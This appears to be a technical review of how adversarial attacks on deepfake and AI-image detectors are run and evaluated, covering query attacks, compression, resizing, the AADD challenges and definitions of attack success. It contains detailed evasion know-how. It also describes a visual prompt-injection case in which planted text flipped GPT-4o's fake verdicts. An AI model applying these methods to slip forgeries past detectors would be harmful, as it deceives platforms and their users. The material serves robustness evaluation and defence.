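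The attacker first blends the starting image with the fake and uses binary search to find the point where the label flips. If the two images differ by at most 64 brightness steps, six queries locate that point to within one step. The attacker then submits small random variations around it. The detector labels some "real" and some "fake", and the attacker uses these labels to infer which way the decision boundary faces. The attacker moves along the boundary, searches back towards the fake and repeats the process, so the distance to the fake shrinks.

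Because these attacks query near the decision boundary, the detector flags about half of their queries. *Rewriting the Budget* gives more weight to flagged queries than to unflagged ones and adapts the attacks to make fewer of them. This is a sensible way to model a platform that suspends accounts for posting fakes.

### The first query attacks on deepfake detectors

In 2020, Hussain and colleagues used the gradient estimate against two detectors of manipulated video, XceptionNet and MesoNet. The attacker knew how the system found and cropped faces and could see the classifier's probabilities, but not its architecture or weights. With a budget of 16/255, the attack averaged 985 queries per frame. In uncompressed video, XceptionNet labelled 94.7% of the attacked frames real and MesoNet 85.9%, according to the results table (the text gives slightly higher figures). The attack fooled a third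 detector, which analyses seven frames at a time, 88.0% of the time. A version designed to survive video compression took 2,153 queries per frame.

The white-box attack fooled both frame-by-frame detectors more than 98% of the time, so hiding the weights made little difference to the success rate. But it did lead to larger changes to the image. Against XceptionNet, the average ℓ∞ distance was about 11 brightness steps, compared with 1 for the white-box attack. Some of MesoNet's failures were not caused by the attack, since its accuracy without an attack was between 77% and 90%, depending on the type of fake.

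At 985 queries per frame, attacking a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second takes about 295,000 queries. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) wrote in an extended version of the study, *Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks*, that a provider could easily stop the attack by limiting access, and they turned to transfer attacks as the more practical threat.

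Levy and Liebmann (2024), in *Nearly Solved?*, attacked two detectors that they had trained on FaceForensics++. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered images, combines the ones with the best scores and adds random mutations. Over 100 generations of 10 images, with a budget of 10/255, the attack flipped the verdict on 70% of the fakes that LaDeDa had correctly detected and 30.3% of those that a detector built on CLIP had correctly detected. LaDeDa scores 9 × 9 pixel patches separately. Levy and Liebmann attribute the difference to CLIP's representation of what an image shows, which they think is harder to disturb than local pixel patterns.

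The experiment only weakly supports that explanation. Both detectors performed poorly before the attack, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.64. The attack used its full budget of 1,010 queries against each detector, so more queries might have made it more successful against either one. The white-box attacks in RAID reduced three CLIP detectors to an AUC of 0.05 or less, so CLIP detectors are not generally resistant to small perturbations. Effective perturbations may simply have been harder for the genetic search to find.

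### Newer tests

Two later studies gave several score-based attacks 1,000 queries per image. *Take Fake as Real* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors of generated images with a perturbation budget of 20/255. *TIGA* (Du, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors of synthetic faces with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows the attacks' average success rates.

| Attack | Xie: ProGAN images | Xie: VQDM images | Xie: latent diffusion images | Du: faces |
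|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 37% | 38% | 26% | 71% |
| BruSLe | 67% | 75% | 53% | 97% |
| Square Attack | 81% | 79% | 71% | over 99% |

Du and colleagues trained and tested all four detectors on fakes from the same generator, and each was more than 95% accurate before the attack. High accuracy on familiar fakes therefore did not protect the detectors from attack. A developer who tested only with SimBA would also have greatly overestimated the robustness of all four.

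A query attack, like a transfer attack, can reveal a faulty white-box test by fooling the detector more often. In tests by Xie and colleagues on ProGAN images, white-box PGD fooled UnivFD, the CLIP detector by Ojha and colleagues, only 1% of the time, while the query-based Square Attack fooled it 60.5% of the time. The PGD settings are a likelier explanation than Xie and colleagues' conclusion that gradient-based attacks struggle against such detectors, since Eddoubi and colleagues used PGD to reduce a detector from the same group to an AUC of 0.00.

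Xie and colleagues' own attack adjusts eight numbers that control blur, JPEG compression, noise and a spot of light. Searching over these eight numbers is much easier than searching over an image's 150,528 pixel values, and the attack succeeded on 88% to 97% of images on average.

Queries also work well combined with surrogates. While a diffusion model is still generating the face, Du and colleagues' attack takes a direction from three surrogates and corrects it with queries. It fooled the target every time, compared with an average of 83% of the time without the queries and 94% without the surrogates. The surrogates were trained on the same data as the target, so they probably helped more than a forger's would.

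In *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a less skilled attacker who sees only labels and uses ordinary image editing. They turned advice from public websites into 156 editing tools and applied them to 105 generated images. Each tool had up to five settings per image, and it succeeded if any of them made the detector label the image real. Across six detectors, the best tool succeeded on 25% to 100% of the fakes the detector had caught, while the average tool succeeded on only 3% to 23%.

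Li and colleagues then combined eight of the strongest tools, which gave up to 1,275 edited versions of each image. Against every detector, more than 80% of the fakes had at least one version that passed. They point out that this doesn't measure the chance of success on a single try. They also chose the eight tools based on how well they worked on the same images, so a forger starting from scratch would probably do worse.

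### What the evaluator has to fix and report

The query budget is the maximum number of submissions per image. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) includes this limit in its definition of a score-based attack, which fails if it doesn't succeed within the budget. *GreedyPixel* (2025) found that the limit markedly affects success, especially on difficult images. A success rate is therefore incomplete without the query budget, just as it is without the perturbation budget.

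Evaluators should report a curve of success against queries, because single figures can mislead. Suppose attack A fools 40 of 100 fakes with 50 queries each. Attack B fools the same 40 with 50 queries each, and another 45 with 2,000 each. B is better, but it averages 1,082 queries per successful image, compared with 50 for A. A curve would show that the two are equal up to 50 queries and that B fools more fakes when allowed 2,000.

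The report should also state exactly what the answers contain. If the three-pixel detector rounded its scores to one decimal place, the four answers in the table above would be 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and the estimated gradient for pixel 1 would be zero. Moving only the other two pixels lowers the score to 0.56, so the image still counts as fake. A tester who runs the network directly sees many more decimal places than the deployed service may return, so the test should use the service's output format. Rounding is only a partial defence, since an attacker can use larger shifts or switch to a label-only attack.

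Rate limits determine how long an attack takes. If a platform allowed 100 checks a day, Hussain and colleagues' attack would need about ten days per frame and eight years for the ten-second clip. An attacker with many accounts could go faster, but the operator could look for long runs of nearly identical images across accounts, an approach known as stateful detection. An evaluator should report the limit per account along with the number of queries, so that readers can estimate how long the attack would take, and say whether the operator monitors for similar queries.

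### Submitting different fakes until one passes

Carlini and Farid's forger, who uploads one fake profile picture after another, needs none of these algorithms. The average of ten submissions at a TPR of 90% assumes that the trials are independent, and it comes from

$$\frac{1}{1-\text{TPR}} = \frac{1}{0.1} = 10.$$

If a detector has a true positive rate (TPR) of 90%, the chance that at least one of $k$ fakes passes is $1 - 0.9^k$, which is 65% for 10 submissions and 90% for 22. At a TPR of 99%, the average number of submissions needed to get one fake through rises from 10 to 100, still far fewer than most pixel attacks need. Against Miyachi and Uys's system, which has a TPR of 24% at a false positive rate of 1%, the average would be 1.3.

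Submissions often aren't independent trials. Suppose a detector catches every image from nine generators and misses every image from a tenth generator. Its average TPR is 90%, but a forger using one of the nine would never succeed, while one using the tenth would succeed on the first try. *PolyJuice Makes It Real* (Dehdashtian, Morshed et al., 2025) found that, without any attack, the share of fakes that passed as real ranged from 12.8% to 84.0%, depending on the detector, the generator and the image size. If trials were independent, getting one fake through at those rates would take an average of 7.8 and 1.2 submissions, respectively.

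A forger can also learn from the fakes a detector misses. Dehdashtian and colleagues compared 20,000 fakes that a detector caught with 20,000 that it missed, found the direction in the generator's internal representation that separated the two groups, and shifted new images toward the missed group. The method needs only the detector's labels. Averaged over nine combinations of generator and image size, the share of fakes that passed rose from 59.6% to 89.4% for one detector and from 53.7% to 91.7% for the other. Collecting 20,000 misses at a miss rate of 12.8% would take about 156,000 submissions, but the forger does this only once and can then make any number of images without further queries. A count of queries per image would leave out these initial submissions, so an evaluator should report them separately.

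Repeated submission works best when many different fakes would serve the attacker's purpose. Someone who wants a profile picture can use any plausible face, while someone faking a particular politician at a particular event has fewer options, though a generator can still produce many versions.

A perturbation budget can't capture this attack because the forger submits different fakes until one passes and alters none of them. The evaluation would therefore use a budget of zero, where robust accuracy is just the detector's ordinary accuracy. If the detector catches 90% of fakes, a forger who keeps submitting new ones has more than a 10% chance of getting at least one through. The share of forgers who succeed within 1, 10 or 100 submissions would be more informative than the detection rate for single images.

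### Changing what the image means

Semantic attacks change the content or context of an image rather than adding a pattern of noise. Levy and Liebmann tried one on GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, which they asked to judge whether each picture was real or fake. They added faint text that looked like a file path and implied that the picture came from a set of genuine images. The text flipped 6.6% of the model's correct "fake" verdicts without any earlier queries to the model. In some of these cases, the model explained that it saw no evidence of manipulation and didn't mention the text.

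The effect was small, but the attack doesn't exploit the same weakness as PGD. The text changed no pixel value by more than about 18 brightness steps, and its wording produced the effect. A scrambled version with the same perturbation size would presumably have done much less, so we can learn little about the attack from the size of the change.

Other semantic changes far exceed any usual budget. A new hairstyle or a different background can change thousands of pixels by 100 steps or more, and the result may suit the forger just as well. Du and colleagues' attack can alter hair colour or skin tone, and like Carlini and Farid's StyleGAN attack, it leaves no original to measure a distance from. Even a slight rotation, such as one of Li and colleagues' tools applies, can shift edges enough to exceed an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, although a viewer would hardly notice.

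Li and colleagues limited distortion with a structural similarity score instead, but they note that this score doesn't guarantee that an image looks natural or keeps its meaning. For semantic attacks, an evaluator needs people to judge whether the altered picture is still convincing and still shows what the forger wants.

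## How do image size, resizing and compression change the result?

A detector's network rarely reads the exact file that the forger submitted. A platform may shrink and recompress an upload, and the detector then crops or resizes it to fit the network. These steps can weaken an adversarial perturbation, but they can also erase the traces that reveal a fake. A test result therefore depends on which steps the evaluator included and whether the attacker accounted for them.

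### Cropping or resizing

Suppose a detector's network takes 224 × 224 pixels and the image is 1024 × 1024. The detector can crop the image or shrink it. Cropping leaves the remaining pixels unchanged, so fine noise patterns survive, but the crop covers less than 5% of the image and can miss an altered face entirely. Shrinking keeps the whole picture but merges about 21 original pixels into each new one, which removes most patterns that change from one pixel to the next.

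Pellegrini and colleagues compared the two using four pretrained networks on the AI-GenBench benchmark, which orders 36 image generators by release date. They measured the AUC on generators newer than those in the training data. In some tests the detector scored only the resized image, and in others it combined that score with the average score of five crops. The table gives the average AUC in per cent.

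| Network | Trained and tested on resized images | Trained on resized images, tested on both | Trained on crops, tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 94.56 | 94.75 | 94.73 |
| ViT-L CLIP | 92.05 | 91.77 | 88.42 |
| ResNet-50 CLIP | 85.08 | 82.18 | 84.56 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.76 | 86.67 | 86.50 |

For DINOv2, the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Adding crops lowered the two smaller networks' scores by two to three points when they had trained on resized images. Pellegrini and colleagues conclude that training and testing on resized images is the most reliable choice. They didn't attack any of the images, though, and the most accurate option isn't necessarily the hardest to attack, because cropping leaves the perturbation in the remaining pixels intact while resizing changes it.

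### Where to compute the attack

In an attack at input resolution, the evaluator resizes the image first and then perturbs the 224 × 224 version that the network receives. This takes little computation, and every image has the same number of values to change. But a forger can submit only a file, which the detector then resizes. An attack at native resolution perturbs the file itself and runs the resizing step as part of the attack.

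This works because resizing is simple arithmetic. Each pixel of the resized image $z$ is a weighted average of pixels in the original $x$, so the whole step is a multiplication by a matrix of weights, $z = Rx$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_x L = R^{\top}\,\nabla_z L.$$

When gradients are passed back through resizing, each original pixel receives the sum of the gradients of the new pixels it contributed to, each multiplied by its weight in that new pixel. If the software averages blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, every pixel in a block gets one sixteenth of the new pixel's gradient. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves all 16 pixels in the same direction by a full step. In 2020, Hussain and colleagues passed gradients back this way by writing the resizing step as a layer of the network, and computed the perturbation on the face crop at its original size.

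When resizing averages each block of 16 pixels, an attacker at native resolution can do almost everything that an attacker at input resolution can, by copying each value of the smaller perturbation into all 16 pixels of its block. The native-resolution attacker can't do more, because the average of 16 changes of at most 8 brightness steps is also at most 8 steps. The two tests should therefore give nearly the same result, with differences only from rounding and from pixels that are already close to black or white.

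Attacks at native resolution and at input resolution can give different results when the original image is smaller than the detector's input. A 112 × 112 colour face crop has 37,632 values, which the detector enlarges to 150,528. A perturbation added before enlargement becomes smooth, because neighbouring values come from the same few original pixels. An attack at input resolution can change all 150,528 values independently, so it can use patterns that enlarging the crop could not produce, and it makes the detector look weaker than it is. Attacks at native resolution therefore give a better estimate of what a forger can do. A result at input resolution describes only the network, without the resizing step, and the evaluator should label it that way.

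### The same budget at two sizes

If every value of an image with $n$ values changes by $\varepsilon$, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the norm is 12.2 for a 224 × 224 colour image and 55.6 for a 1024 × 1024 one. To keep the norm at 12.2 on the larger image, an attacker who changes every value equally can change each by only 1.75/255.

Whether the larger image helps the attacker depends on the detector. If the detector shrinks the image by averaging, no value that reaches the network changes by more than 8/255, and the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation at the network's input is again at most 12.2. If the detector scores separate crops at full size, a 1024 × 1024 image holds 16 crops that don't overlap, and the attacker can perturb each by an ℓ2 norm of up to 12.2. An ℓ∞ budget therefore carries over between image sizes better than an ℓ2 budget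 does, at least for detectors that resize, and an ℓ2 budget is hard to interpret without the image size.

The resampling method also matters. Suppose an attacker changes every pixel in a 4 × 4 block by 8 brightness steps, up or down, and software then shrinks the image by a factor of four in each direction. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) change in the resulting pixel.

| Change within the block | Average of all 16 pixels | Bilinear, reading the 4 central pixels | Nearest neighbour, reading 1 pixel |
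|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels in the same direction | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Each pixel up or down at random | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Checkerboard | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Every resizing method preserves a change that is constant across the block. Changes with random signs partly cancel when averaged. Their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so the average of 16 is typically a quarter of the original size. Averaging removes a checkerboard pattern completely.

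The bilinear column describes software that reads only the four original pixels nearest to the centre of each new one. An attacker who knows this can leave the other 12 pixels alone. But if the detector averages all 16 pixels, changing four of them by 8 steps moves the result by only 2. The name "bilinear" covers both behaviours, because some software libraries widen the area they read when they shrink an image and others don't. Bicubic and Lanczos resampling give some pixels negative weights, so the change after resizing can exceed the original budget. An evaluator should therefore run the deployed system's own resizing code, not another function with the same name.

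The table also suggests one reason transfer attacks fail. A perturbation computed on a surrogate that crops images can contain a lot of fine detail, much of which cancels out when the target shrinks the image.

### Are larger inputs easier to attack?

For small changes, the most that an ℓ∞ attack can move a detector's output is roughly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient:

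$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |g_i|.$$

In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, an attack that changes each of the $n$ input values by at most $\varepsilon$ can change the output by up to $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A larger input adds more terms to the sum, but the weights usually have to be smaller to keep the output from growing with the image. If the weights have random signs, shrinking $m$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ keeps the output at its usual size. The attack's effect then grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so doubling the input's width and height doubles the effect.

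That argument assumes that the extra pixels come with new, independent weights. Adding a layer that averages 4 × 4 blocks in front of a 224 × 224 network gives the input 16 times as many values, but makes each gradient entry a sixteenth as large, so the sum and the vulnerability stay the same. Vulnerability depends on how the network uses the additional pixels, and training can raise or lower it.

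In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pan and Zufelt (2020) trained classifiers on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing at half, normal and double size. Without a defence, the smallest images, 14 × 14 pixels, were the most robust to white-box attacks, with one exception. When they compressed or smoothed the images before classification, larger images tended to do better at small perturbation budgets, probably because the processing destroyed too much of the smallest ones. At a budget of 16/255, the 14 × 14 images were often far more robust than the 56 × 56 ones.

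The doubled images contain no more detail than the originals, so attackers had more input values to change in the larger networks, while the networks had no extra information to use. Deepfake detectors differ because shrinking an image can remove the traces they need. A smaller input might make a detector harder to attack but worse at finding fakes, and judging whether shrinking is worthwhile requires measuring both effects.

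### When the detector crops the face

In the ImageCLEF competition, Kim and colleagues spread perturbations of at most 2/255 over whole images of 256 × 256 pixels. Cropping to the face weakened these perturbations, and although some detectors were still fooled, others recovered sharply.

This happens because the detectors crop and scale the image differently. If the face fills a 128 × 128 region of a 256 × 256 frame, a detector that reads the whole frame shrinks it from 256 to 224 pixels, while a detector that reads only the face enlarges the crop from 128 to 224. The same perturbation therefore reaches the second detector at twice the scale and in a different position, and cropping removes the three quarters of it that lay outside the face.

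Kim and colleagues tested only one attack design, at 2/255, which is too little evidence for their claim that evading both kinds of detector at this budget is "structurally infeasible". Hussain and colleagues easily evaded detectors that use face crops, at up to 16/255, because they computed the attack through the crop. The difficulty arises when a single perturbation has to fool both a whole-frame model and a face model. An operator could exploit this by running both models on every image and flagging any image that either classifies as fake, although this would also combine the two models' false alarms.

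### What compression does to a perturbation

JPEG splits an image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from flat to finely striped. It divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed number, the quantisation step, and rounds to a whole number. Low quality settings use large steps, and the finest patterns usually get the largest ones, so compression damages perturbations made of fine detail the most.

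Rounding can erase a change or magnify it. Suppose a pattern has a strength of 23 and the rounding step is 10. JPEG rounds 2.3 to 2, and the decoder restores a strength of 20. If a perturbation raises the strength by 1.5, to 24.5, JPEG still stores 2 and the change disappears. If it raises the strength by 3, to 26, JPEG stores 3 and the decoder restores 30, so a change of 3 becomes a change of 10. An attacker who accounts for the rounding can push selected patterns just past a rounding threshold.

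Ordinary gradients can't find those patterns. The output of rounding is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and nothing passes back to the pixels. Differentiable JPEG replaces rounding with a smooth function. A common choice is

$$\text{round}(u) + \big(u - \text{round}(u)\big)^3.$$

At $u = 2.3$, the smooth version of rounding gives 2.03, close to the true value of 2, but its slope is 0.27 instead of zero. At 2.45 the slope is 0.61, so the gradient is larger for patterns that are close to rounding to a different integer. The attack uses the smooth version to choose its direction, and the evaluator should measure success with a real JPEG encoder.

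Kim and colleagues first tried blurring the perturbation to keep it out of the fine patterns. This worked against frequency-based detectors, but it cut off the gradient through SRM, a detector that filters for fine noise, and none of the images evaded SRM. They then replaced the blur with simulated JPEG compression at quality 80, applied before each pass through their surrogate models, and 83.4% of the images evaded SRM.

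Compression on its own fools some detectors but not others. Kim and colleagues report that JPEG compression or adjusting the colour histogram can make frequency-based detectors miss a fake. Against a detector built on the pretrained networks SigLIP and DINOv2, their early attempts succeeded 8% of the time, and PGD raised this to 96.9%.

### Expectation over transformation

A forger usually doesn't know what compression quality a platform will use, but expectation over transformation (EoT) can help. Neekhara and colleagues used it to cope with different face crops, averaging the attack's loss over random shifts and resizings. Averaging over likely forms of compression, or over stand-ins for it such as blurs, favours perturbations that survive processing.

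In an invented example, a detector's logit for "fake" exceeds its logit for "real" by 2.0, and the attacker can choose between two perturbations within the budget.

| Perturbation | Gap without compression | Gap after compression |
|---|---|---|
| Fine detail | −4.0 | 1.5 |
| Smooth | −2.0 | −1.0 |

An attack optimised without compression produces a fine-detail perturbation, because that most reduces the gap between the detector's "fake" and "real" scores, but the platform's compression turns the label back to "fake". Hussain and colleagues' loss counts the gap, the "fake" score minus the "real" score, only while it is positive. Averaged over the compressed and uncompressed conditions, that loss is 0.75 for the fine perturbation and 0 for the smooth one. Expectation over transformation (EoT) minimises this average, so it selects the smooth perturbation, which works in both conditions.

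The perturbation is only as general as the set of transformations used to optimize it. Each additional transformation sampled requires another pass through the network, and Hussain and colleagues sampled 12 per step.

### The first tests with video codecs

Hussain and colleagues also measured early on how much compression weakens an attack. They saved attacked videos in MJPEG, which compresses each frame separately as a JPEG, and measured the share of frames that the detector labelled real. In their white-box attack, compression reduced this share from 99.85% to 58.46% for XceptionNet, but only from 98.15% to 92.72% for MesoNet.

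The new attack added EoT over blurs, noise, shifts, and shrinking then enlarging. With MJPEG compression, it fooled XceptionNet on 98.23% of frames and MesoNet on 99.50%, according to the results table (the text gives slightly different figures). Much of the improvement came from larger perturbations, as the figures for XceptionNet show.

| Attack on XceptionNet | Average ℓ∞ distance | Frames labelled real after MJPEG |
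|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.004 (1 brightness step) | 58.46% |
| Plain | 0.008 (2 steps) | 74.69% |
| With EoT | 0.008 (2 steps) | 84.96% |
| With EoT | 0.013 (3.3 steps) | 98.23% |

At equal distortion, EoT added about 10 points. The other 30 points of the improvement came with larger distortion. An evaluation that compares attacks with and without EoT should therefore report the distortion each attack actually used, which can differ threefold even when both have the same maximum limit.

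Compression also weakened the query attacks. The query attack's success rate against XceptionNet fell from 94.73% to 63.69%, a smaller drop than the plain white-box attack's, but EoT raised it only to 83.94%. Against the detector that processes seven frames at a time, the query attack's success rate fell further, from 87.99% to 24.43%, while the white-box attack's fell from 100% to 77.67%. EoT returned the white-box attack to 100% but raised the query attack only to 51.02%.

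The last experiment used H.264, the usual format for online video, which also compresses across frames by storing the differences between them. At a quantisation factor of 40, the heavy compression that FaceForensics++ uses for its low-quality videos, the white-box attack with EoT still fooled XceptionNet on 80.39% of frames and MesoNet on 90.50%. The set of transformations didn't include H.264 or JPEG, so blurs and resizing were a good enough stand-in for a real codec. These rates show that attacked videos can get through, but they don't isolate how much the attack contributed, because they count every frame labelled real, including any frames the detector would have missed after compression without an attack.

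Compression alone can greatly reduce a detector's performance, and the size of the loss depends on how the detector was trained. Pellegrini and colleagues tested their detectors on images that had gone through simulated social-media processing with up to three rounds of JPEG compression. Training with strong distortions and one round of JPEG gave an average AUC of 90.11%. Training with milder distortions raised the average to 92.33% with one round and 93.34% with up to three. ResNet-50 gained most, rising from 85.08% to 92.77%.

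### What "low quality" means in AADD-2025

The Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors (AADD) challenge, held at the ACM Multimedia conference in 2025, asked participants to alter fake images so that four classifiers would label them real. The organisers released two of the classifiers, a ResNet and a DenseNet, and kept the other two hidden. They supplied fakes at two levels of quality, each including images from generative adversarial networks and from diffusion models.

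According to IPLAB, the low-quality images are resized and then compressed at varying quality factors to imitate social media. "Low quality" therefore doesn't just mean low resolution, although the winning team described the split as one of image resolution. The challenge page gives neither the sizes nor the quality factors.

The two sets also come from partly different generators. Both include images from StyleGAN 3, DeepAI, HotPotAI, Nvidia's Sana and Tencent's Hunyuan. Only the high-quality set includes Adobe Firefly, Flux 1.1 Pro, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and StyleGAN 2, while only the low-quality set includes Flux.1, Freepik, the original StyleGAN and a variant of Stable Diffusion. So a difference in results between the sets could come from image size, compression or the generators, and the challenge offers no way to separate their effects.

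Thirteen teams received scores, which combined the similarity between each original and its altered copy with the number of classifiers fooled. In the organisers' summary, *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*, Battiato, Casu and colleagues (2025) report that attacks on a generator's internal representation did better than attacks on pixels. In *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization*, the winners, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), used a diffusion model to convert each fake into the model's internal representation, altered that, and regenerated the picture. Attacks they computed on a ResNet-50 fooled a DenseNet-121 every time, at a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.78. A conventional pixel attack succeeded 15% of the time at 8/255, with an SSIM of 0.79, and 43% of the time at 16/255, with an SSIM of 0.60. But both networks are of the types that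 the organisers released, so this comparison is weak evidence about the hidden classifiers.

The runners-up, Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025), published their results on the hidden classifiers in *MIG-COW*. Their attack combined the gradients of several surrogates by following the direction they share and adding a smaller component specific to individual models. With a budget of 0.02, or about 5 brightness steps, it fooled the two released classifiers 99.96% of the time and the hidden ones 7.16% of the time. The version they submitted also used a vision transformer as a surrogate, with the same architecture as one of the hidden classifiers. That version fooled the matching hidden classifier on only 1.5% of images, compared with 3.5% without the extra surrogate. Seo and colleagues point out that the added model recognised only about 70% of the fakes to begin with, so it was a poor stand-in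 despite its matching architecture.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Battiato and colleagues' statement that the top two teams' attacks transferred well "even against Vision Transformers". The submitted version scored 2,709 points and the winners scored 2,740, so a team could finish close to the top by fooling little more than the two classifiers it had been given. Seo and colleagues pooled the 693 high-quality and 710 low-quality images, so we can't tell from their results whether image quality made a difference.

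### Separate results for the two sets

Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026) do report the sets separately in *ARMOR++*. In their attack, language models choose settings for five attack methods, and a search procedure mixes the resulting perturbations. They used three convolutional networks as surrogates and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, as targets. They trained all five detectors themselves on the challenge's data, so none of the five is one of the challenge's hidden classifiers. The table gives the share of fakes that the targets labelled real.

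| Target | Attack | Low quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ARMOR++ | 44.3% | 32.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | AutoAttack's PGD | 19.6% | 14.9% |
| Swin-B | ARMOR++ | 40.8% | 28.7% |
| Swin-B | AutoAttack's PGD | 18.3% | 13.1% |

Every attack did worse on the high-quality images. For ARMOR++ the gap is about 12 points on both targets, too large to be chance in samples of about 700 images. Poor detection before the attack doesn't explain the gap, since the targets recognised at least 98.6% of the low-quality fakes and about 97.5% of the high-quality ones. Korgialas and colleagues think high-quality images are harder to attack because their traces are subtler and more spread out. The cause is uncertain, though, because compression may also have left fewer traces to hide in the low-quality images, and the generators differ between the two sets.

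Resolution is the least likely explanation, because Korgialas and colleagues resized every image in both sets to 224 × 224 pixels. The attacks also had different perturbation budgets. ARMOR++ starts at 8/255 but can increase its budget to 16/255 when progress stalls, while AutoAttack stayed at 8/255. Without this increase, ARMOR++'s success rate on ViT-B/16 fell from 44.3% to 37.4%.

Korgialas and colleagues' formula counts any fake labelled real as a success, yet their weakest attacks succeed on 0.1% to 0.3% of images, fewer than the target detectors missed without an attack. The published rates probably leave out fakes that were misclassified from the start. This would shift the figures by a point or two, which doesn't affect the 12-point gap.

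Korgialas and colleagues also tried resizing as a defence. The detector shrank each image to a random size between 200 and 224 pixels, padded it back to 224 and averaged its predictions over five draws. ARMOR++'s success rate against ViT-B/16 fell from 44.3% to 27.6% on the low-quality set and from 32.1% to 19.8% on the high-quality one. A size change of at most 11% thus stopped more than a third of the successful attacks. The attack didn't average over random sizes, as EoT would have, so the results show how fragile the perturbations were but not how well the defence would hold against an attack that accounted for resizing.

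### AADD-2026

In the second edition of the challenge, participants attacked 1,600 fakes, and the organisers put the submitted images through randomly chosen JPEG or JPEG-AI compression and processing like that of social media before scoring them (IPLAB, *AADD-2026*, 2026). JPEG-AI uses neural networks to compress and rebuild the picture, so it alters an image differently from the block-by-block rounding of ordinary JPEG. The organisers had trained eight classifiers and released two, one of which works on the frequency components of an image. They scored submissions with six, but the challenge page doesn't make clear whether those were the six unreleased ones.

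Of the ten teams that received scores, the University of Salerno's FakeBusters won with 5,562 points, followed by another Salerno team with 4,726 and a third team with 2,846. If a fooled classifier earns at most one point per image, as it did in 2025, the winners fooled an average of at least 3.5 of the six classifiers per image. Only two of the six had been released, so the winners' perturbations must have transferred to unreleased classifiers and survived processing, unless the processing itself caused many of the errors.

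That last possibility is serious because the published scores include no result for the same 1,600 fakes processed but not attacked. They also don't separate JPEG from JPEG-AI or from the social-media steps. The 2026 rules are closer to real use than the 2025 rules, but the totals don't show which kind of processing is hardest for attacks to survive.

### A grid of test conditions

An evaluator can avoid these ambiguities by varying native size, input size, resampling method and compression separately, and by using the same fakes and real images under every condition. Separate collections for each quality level would bring back the problem in AADD-2025, and compressing only the fakes would let the detector succeed by recognising compression. Shrinking a large fake also removes some of the generator's traces, so the result is not equivalent to an image generated at the smaller size. An evaluator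 who wants to cover both should list them as separate native conditions.

Three native sizes, two input sizes, three resampling methods and four compression settings make 72 combinations. Measuring the clean AUC (the AUC without an attack) takes only one pass through the detector per image, so it is practical for all 72. Attacks take far more computation, so the evaluator may have to run them on only some combinations. These should include the deployed system's usual settings and the combinations where changing one factor moved the clean AUC most.

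Each attacked cell needs two results, one from an attack that assumes simple processing and one from an attack that accounts for that cell's resizing and compression through EoT or differentiable JPEG. The budget should apply to the submitted file in both attacks. The following excerpt from such a grid uses invented numbers. The simple attack assumes bilinear resizing from four pixels and no compression.

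| Native size | Input size | Resampling | Compression | Clean AUC | AUC, simple attack | AUC, attack on this cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 | 224 | Bilinear, 4 pixels | None | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1024 | 224 | Averaging | None | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 1024 | 384 | Averaging | None | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| 1024 | 224 | Averaging | JPEG, quality 70 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| 256 | 224 | Averaging | JPEG, quality 50 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

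The last column shows that averaging and compression mostly defeat an attack designed for other conditions, so results from the simple attack alone would overstate how well they protect the detector. In the bottom row, the simple attack lowers the AUC by only 0.07 because the detector was already close to guessing before the attack. Reporting only the attacked AUC would make that row look like one of the most robust in the table.

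## Which numbers should an evaluation report?

The most useful result is the share of fakes that a detector catches at a fixed, low false positive rate (FPR), both before an attack and after the strongest attack the tester could find. Few papers report this. Most give an attack success rate (ASR) or an AUC instead, and the different ways they calculate ASR can give results more than 20 percentage points apart on the same test.

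### Definitions of attack success

Serrano and colleagues divide the number of attacked images that the detector gets wrong by the number of attacked images. For fakes, this is the share of all attacked fakes that pass as real. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content*, count only the fakes that the detector caught before the attack, and report the share of those that pass afterwards. Eddoubi and colleagues use the relative drop in AUC:

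$$\text{ASR} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{clean}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{attacked}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 fakes before an attack and 180 after it, while its AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.40.

| Definition | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all attacked fakes that pass | 820 / 1,000 | 82% |
| Share of previously caught fakes that pass | 720 / 900 | 80% |
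| Relative drop in AUC | 0.55 / 0.95 | 58% |

The 80% assumes that the attack didn't cause the detector to catch any of the 100 fakes it had missed before.

If the success rate is computed over all attacked fakes, those 100 also count as successes, so an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of 10%.

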